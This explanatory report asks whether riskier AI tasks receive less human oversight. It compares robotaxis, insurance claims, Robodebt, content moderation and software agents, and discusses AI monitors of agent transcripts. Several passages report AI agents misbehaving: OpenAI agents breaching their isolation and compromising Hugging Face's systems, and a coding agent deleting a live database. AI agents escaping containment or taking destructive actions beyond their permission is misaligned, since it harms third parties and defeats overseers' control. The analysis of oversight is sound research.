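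Language models could help, because a company no longer has to build a separate classifier for each language. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But running a model in a language is much easier than finding out how well it works there. The DSA requires accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages, and Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram supplied them. X covered seven languages, Pinterest provided no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country. The requirement doesn't cover languages such as Burmese.

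Measuring the accuracy of moderation in one more language costs little compared with moderating that language. A fluent speaker who spends a minute on each post can check 500 removals in a little over a working day. If she finds 50 mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that between about 8% and 13% of its removals in that language are wrong. To find threats the software missed, she would also need to read posts it left up, especially those users had reported. The company has to find and pay such a speaker, and in a small market it may have little commercial reason to do so before violence starts.

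## Do the riskiest tasks get the least oversight?

Some of the riskiest tasks in the four settings get no human check, and others get the most careful one available. The table compares eleven tasks. M marks an entry that someone, sometimes only the company itself, has measured or documented. E marks an estimate, usually based on wages and examples from earlier sections. Every entry in the column on who bears the loss is a judgment.

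| Task | Cost of a check | Loss from one error | Who bears most of it | Coverage | Depth | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi brakes or steers | $1 per mile for a monitor (E) | Up to $14 million for a death (E) | Road users and the company | None (M) | None (M) | After a crash (M) |
| Robotaxi asks for help | 21 cents for 30 seconds (E) | From a short delay to a death (E) | Road users and the company | Unknown | Seconds (M) | Before the car acts on the answer (M) |
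| Cigna refuses a small claim | 5 cents (E) | $350 in one case (M) | Patient | 100% (M) | 1.2 seconds (M) | Before (M) |
| UnitedHealth ends nursing care | Unknown | Over $100,000 (E) | Patient | All refusals, according to the company (M) | Unknown | Before (M) |
| Robodebt issues a debt | Unknown | A$4,000 on average (E) | Benefit recipient | Almost none (E) | None (E) | After, if the person objects (M) |
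| OpenAI's coding agent takes a routine step | 17 cents (E) | Usually small (E) | The agent's user | 0.03% (M) | Unknown | Before (M) |
| Coding agent deletes a live database | $5 for five minutes (E) | Tens of thousands of dollars (E) | The user's company and its customers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Personal agent makes a purchase | 8 cents (E) | $40 (E) | User | 100% (M) | 15 seconds (E) | Before (M) |
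| TikTok removes a post in the EU | 50 cents (E) | Usually small (E) | Author | 6% (M) | Unknown | Before removal or on appeal (M) |
| Meta bans an account | $4 (E) | $500 (E) | User | Appeals only (M) | Unknown | After (M) |
| Meta reports suspected child exploitation | $4 (E) | Unknown, but very large | The child or the accused | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The $14 million is roughly what US transport regulators consider worth spending to prevent one death. The nursing-care figure assumes most of a year at more than $10,000 a month.

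Coverage is more closely related to volume and rules than to the size of the loss. Among the six tasks with smaller losses, coverage ranges from almost nothing to 100%. Among the five with the largest losses, it is 100% for one, zero for another and unknown for three. Coverage is lowest for most of the tasks that software performs millions of times, and it reaches 100% where a law or company policy requires a person's approval. Robodebt is an exception, since its 20,000 letters a week is a low volume compared with those tasks. Depth is unknown for six of the eleven tasks, so even full coverage may consist of checks as superficial as Cigna's.

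### Comparing tasks within each setting

Comparing tasks within a setting reveals more about the effect of stakes than comparing a car ride with a deleted post, because those two differ in too many other ways.

Robotaxis fit the hypothesis if one counts all their decisions, since a person may check whether the cabin is clean but nobody checks the decision to brake for a child. This difference is weak evidence about the role of cost, though, because no remote worker could respond in time to check the braking. Among the cases that reach a person, Waymo gives collisions and dealings with the police to its senior team, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

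Riskier back-office decisions sometimes get more oversight, but not always. By UnitedHealth's account, a decision to end someone's nursing care gets far more attention than Cigna gave to small claims. Robodebt had almost no checks, even though its recipients were often poor and could lose far more than the debt.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, allows a rough test on a larger scale. Firms rated 16% of their AI uses as high in "materiality" and described 2% as making decisions fully autonomously. The published results don't show how many uses were both. Even if all the autonomous uses were high in materiality, they would make up only an eighth of that group. But materiality mostly reflects how important a system is to the firm, including to its solvency. A system that wrongly refuses small loans could get a low rating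 and still seriously harm applicants.

Among software agents, the contrast is clearest with AI companies' own research agents, where people review very little of the work but still make the decisions with obviously high stakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates from the companies' reports that people review less than 0.01% of what these agents do. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. But people still decide whether to start an expensive training run, release a model or weaken the oversight of agents.

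However, a step that looks routine can still do great harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate, although the company had meant to isolate them from each other. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A company can assign a reviewer to a decision it knows is dangerous, but not to one dangerous command hidden among millions of harmless ones.

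Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies at least 50 million transcripts a week. Reading them all would be impractical, because at five minutes each it would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 210 reviewers and cost $26 million a year at $60 an hour. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that, so its choice to read 50 transcripts makes sense only if the AI filters that select them rarely discard anything important.

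Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand the big decisions to AI too. They cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they would finish five times as fast. As the rest of the work speeds up, waiting for a human check holds up more of it. This is a forecast from Apollo Research, a safety organization that wants companies to disclose more, and so far people still make these decisions.

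Content moderation mostly contradicts the hypothesis that the riskiest tasks get the least oversight, since platforms delete spam without human review and reserve moderators for more serious cases. The main exceptions are account bans, which people might review only after an appeal, and threats in languages with few moderators. In both cases, nearly all the harm from an error falls on users and other people outside the company.

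### Where a missing check would be worth its cost

Tasks with higher stakes get fewer checks only if something else outweighs the stakes, such as a low error rate or the firm bearing only a small share of the loss. For ordinary driving, the low error rate is enough. In the earlier example, monitors prevented half of a fleet's serious crashes, at a cost of $20 million per crash prevented. If each crash does $14 million of harm, even a company that paid for all of it would go without monitors.

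A wrongful account ban does far less damage, but each dollar spent on reviewing bans in the earlier example prevents $5 of harm, compared with 70 cents for each dollar spent on monitoring cars. The less dangerous of these two tasks is therefore the one with too little oversight. The platform skips the review because nearly all of the benefit goes to users.

Reports of child exploitation may have high enough stakes to justify more checks. Suppose a wrong report does $10,000 of harm and reviewers catch half of the errors. A $4 review is then worth its cost if more than one report in 1,250 is wrong. The $10,000 figure is probably too low if the police investigate an innocent person. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company already makes these checks.

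In most of the cases where a thorough check would clearly have been worth its cost, the firm or agency that skipped or skimped on it bore little of the loss. Robodebt's errors even brought in money for the government at first, and wrongly refusing claims can save an insurer money. When an AI agent deletes a database, however, the company that let it act without approval often loses its own data.

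*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers broader but indirect evidence that companies focus on losses they would bear themselves. Companies that report to the US securities regulator must warn investors about risks that could matter to them. The researchers compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to independent news media.

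For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or afterwards. For 26%, it gave no warning about any kind of AI harm. These figures measure what companies consider financially important rather than how closely they oversee their AI, because a company may check carefully for a harm that it doesn't mention to investors.

### What firms say about their checks

Most firms report checking AI output, but surveys rarely measure how serious a mistake would be. In early 2025, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a UK government study, surveyed 700 businesses that used AI. Of these, 67% reported significant human input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none. Most used AI to write text, which the person who asked for it would often read anyway. Follow-up interviews found that few businesses had a set procedure for checking. They also found that most AI-powered machinery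 needed a person's authorization, which suggests closer control where an error could injure someone.

Liability may have a similar effect. In a survey described in IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*, 27% of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said employees reviewed all its content before use, and a similar share said they reviewed 20% or less. Full review was much more common in business, legal and other professional services, where clients can sue over bad advice. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria said checking was especially necessary when they had to answer to someone outside the firm.

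Teams that build software agents also rely heavily on people. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of teams used human judgment to evaluate their agents' work, and 52% used an AI judge. Every interviewed team that used an AI judge combined it with human review, for example by sending experts the uncertain cases and a sample of the confident ones. The 74% is a share of teams, though, so a team that checks one output in a thousand counts as much as one that checks them all.

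Surveys about AI autonomy can get very different results depending on how they word the question. British financial regulators found in 2026 that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. An agent that sorts email on its own but needs approval for payments might count as autonomous in the second survey but not as highly autonomous in the first.

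People may also overstate how carefully they check. In a survey of 1,503 Americans, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. When Anthropic had testers approve or refuse an agent's commands, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous one. The groups and tasks differed, but the contrast is a good reason to measure how often people catch problems instead of asking them how often they check.

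### Why incident counts can't give rates

Public databases contain thousands of AI incidents, but they can't show whether riskier tasks get less oversight. They mostly don't record how many actions a person saw or how long the person looked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collected 487 incidents involving agents and had fields for financial loss and for what the agent's tools could do, but too few records had these fields filled in to analyze.

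Perez comes closest to measuring oversight, in a study of 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. He used two language models to determine whether anything had stopped the system, and settled their disagreements. In 80% of the incidents, nothing had. Systems that acted on their own were stopped more often (32%) than those that assisted a person's decision (23%) or had little independence (18%). But many of the stops were decisions by companies, regulators or courts to withdraw a whole system, and some were automatic cutoffs, so these rates don't show how often a human checked the system.

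Even a database that recorded every check would give misleading results unless it also counted the actions that went well. Suppose agents delete a million files, people check 900,000 of the deletions, and a check halves the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. There would be 450 disasters among the checked deletions and 100 among the unchecked ones. A database of all 550 would show a person involved in 82% of them, even though the checks had prevented another 450.

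Real databases also miss many incidents, and some kinds more than others. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that two of the main databases rely on news articles. Journalists cover a fatal robotaxi crash but not a wrongly refused $350 claim, and they usually have nothing to cover when a check prevents a loss. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats the counts as a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. Such counts can show that a problem exists, but not whether it is more common where oversight is thin.

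### Bank transfers, cockpits and operating rooms

Banks commonly have one employee enter a large payment and another approve it. If the approver spends five minutes at $60 an hour, the check costs $5. For $10 million transfers that the bank couldn't recover, the check is worth its cost if it stops one wrong payment in every two million transfers. The bank usually has to cover its own mistakes, so it has good reason to pay for the check even where no law requires it. 凤凰网 reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, and the same incentive may explain why.

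These checks can still fail. In 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them almost $900 million. Three people had approved the payment on a confusing screen. Some lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank spent two years in court before an appeals court ruled in its favor.

US law requires at least two pilots on an airliner, and they spend much of the flight monitoring an autopilot. At an assumed $250 an hour, the second pilot costs $500 on a two-hour flight, or about $3.30 for each of 150 passengers. At $14 million per death, a crash that killed all 150 would do $2.1 billion of harm, so the second pilot is worth the cost if she prevents one such crash in 4.2 million flights. A safety monitor in a robotaxi earns far less but adds $10 to the cost of a ride that may carry only one person.

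Airlines bear much of the loss from a crash, and pilots risk their own lives. Still, the law requiring two pilots probably matters, since manufacturers have explored using a single pilot for part of long flights. Even two pilots can't always prevent a crash. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew hadn't been told it existed. US regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

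In most robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon moves the instruments from a console and the robot makes few decisions. Some orthopedic robots cut bone by themselves, but they follow a plan the surgeon has approved, and she watches and can stop them. She has to be there for the rest of the operation anyway, so having her watch the robot adds little to the cost of the surgery. Medical licensing and malpractice liability give the hospital further reasons to keep her in control.

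In all three cases, one person can guard against a large loss at a small cost relative to the price of the service. A company that handles thousands of cheap actions an hour lacks this advantage, even if a few of them are dangerous.

### Other explanations for thin oversight

A company may leave out the human check because the AI is better than the reviewer. Meta's tests of AI moderators and Anthropic's test of its AI command checker are some evidence for this explanation. To test it, a company could randomly assign cases to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewer, then have experts audit the results. If adding the reviewer doesn't reduce total harm, the check isn't worth having even if it's free. If it does reduce harm and the company still leaves out the check, cost becomes a more likely explanation.

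Speed can also rule out a human check. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent many unwanted orders to the stock market and lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm bore the loss itself and barely survived, so it had a strong reason to prevent the error, but people can't approve orders that computers send in fractions of a second. To separate speed from cost, researchers would need to know how long each action could be delayed without harm. If speed is the main reason for thin oversight, equally risky actions that can wait should get plenty of checks. Robodebt's letters could have waited for weeks, so speed doesn't explain why nobody checked them.

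Managers may also think the AI is more reliable than it is. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of AI model, tool setup and financial task. In 57 of them, the AI passed a demonstration of one correct run on one case. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included sustained accuracy and consistent results, so a manager who relied on the demonstration would have been too optimistic about 25 of the 57. Researchers could test for this misjudgment by asking managers to estimate their system's error rate, then auditing the true rate and telling them the result. If the managers then restore the checks, the problem was misjudgment rather than the cost of checking.

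In other cases, engineers never built a place for a check. Perez found 632 incidents in which nothing stopped the system and a stop would have required something that didn't exist. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 80% of these, and technology was missing in the rest. For systems that acted on their own, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. The overall split depends heavily on Perez's decision to classify deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing legal authority.

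A vendor may have left out an approval button to save money, so a missing button doesn't rule out cost as the cause. A better test would be whether customers use the button once a vendor adds it. If they do, the missing feature was the obstacle. Claude Code already had permission prompts, but people start a quarter of interactive sessions with them switched off, which suggests that the prompts take too much time or that people trust the tool more than they should.

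The EU's new product liability rules cover injuries but not purely financial losses, so they could help test whether firms oversee AI more closely when they bear more of the loss. Researchers could compare robots put on the market before and after the rules start to apply, in countries that have adopted them, with credit-scoring systems as a control group. If makers of the newer robots pay for more remote staff or better reviews while oversight of credit scoring stays the same, the higher liability is a likely reason. The comparison would work best for manufacturers that also run the remote assistance, because they both pay for the harm and decide how much oversight the robots get.
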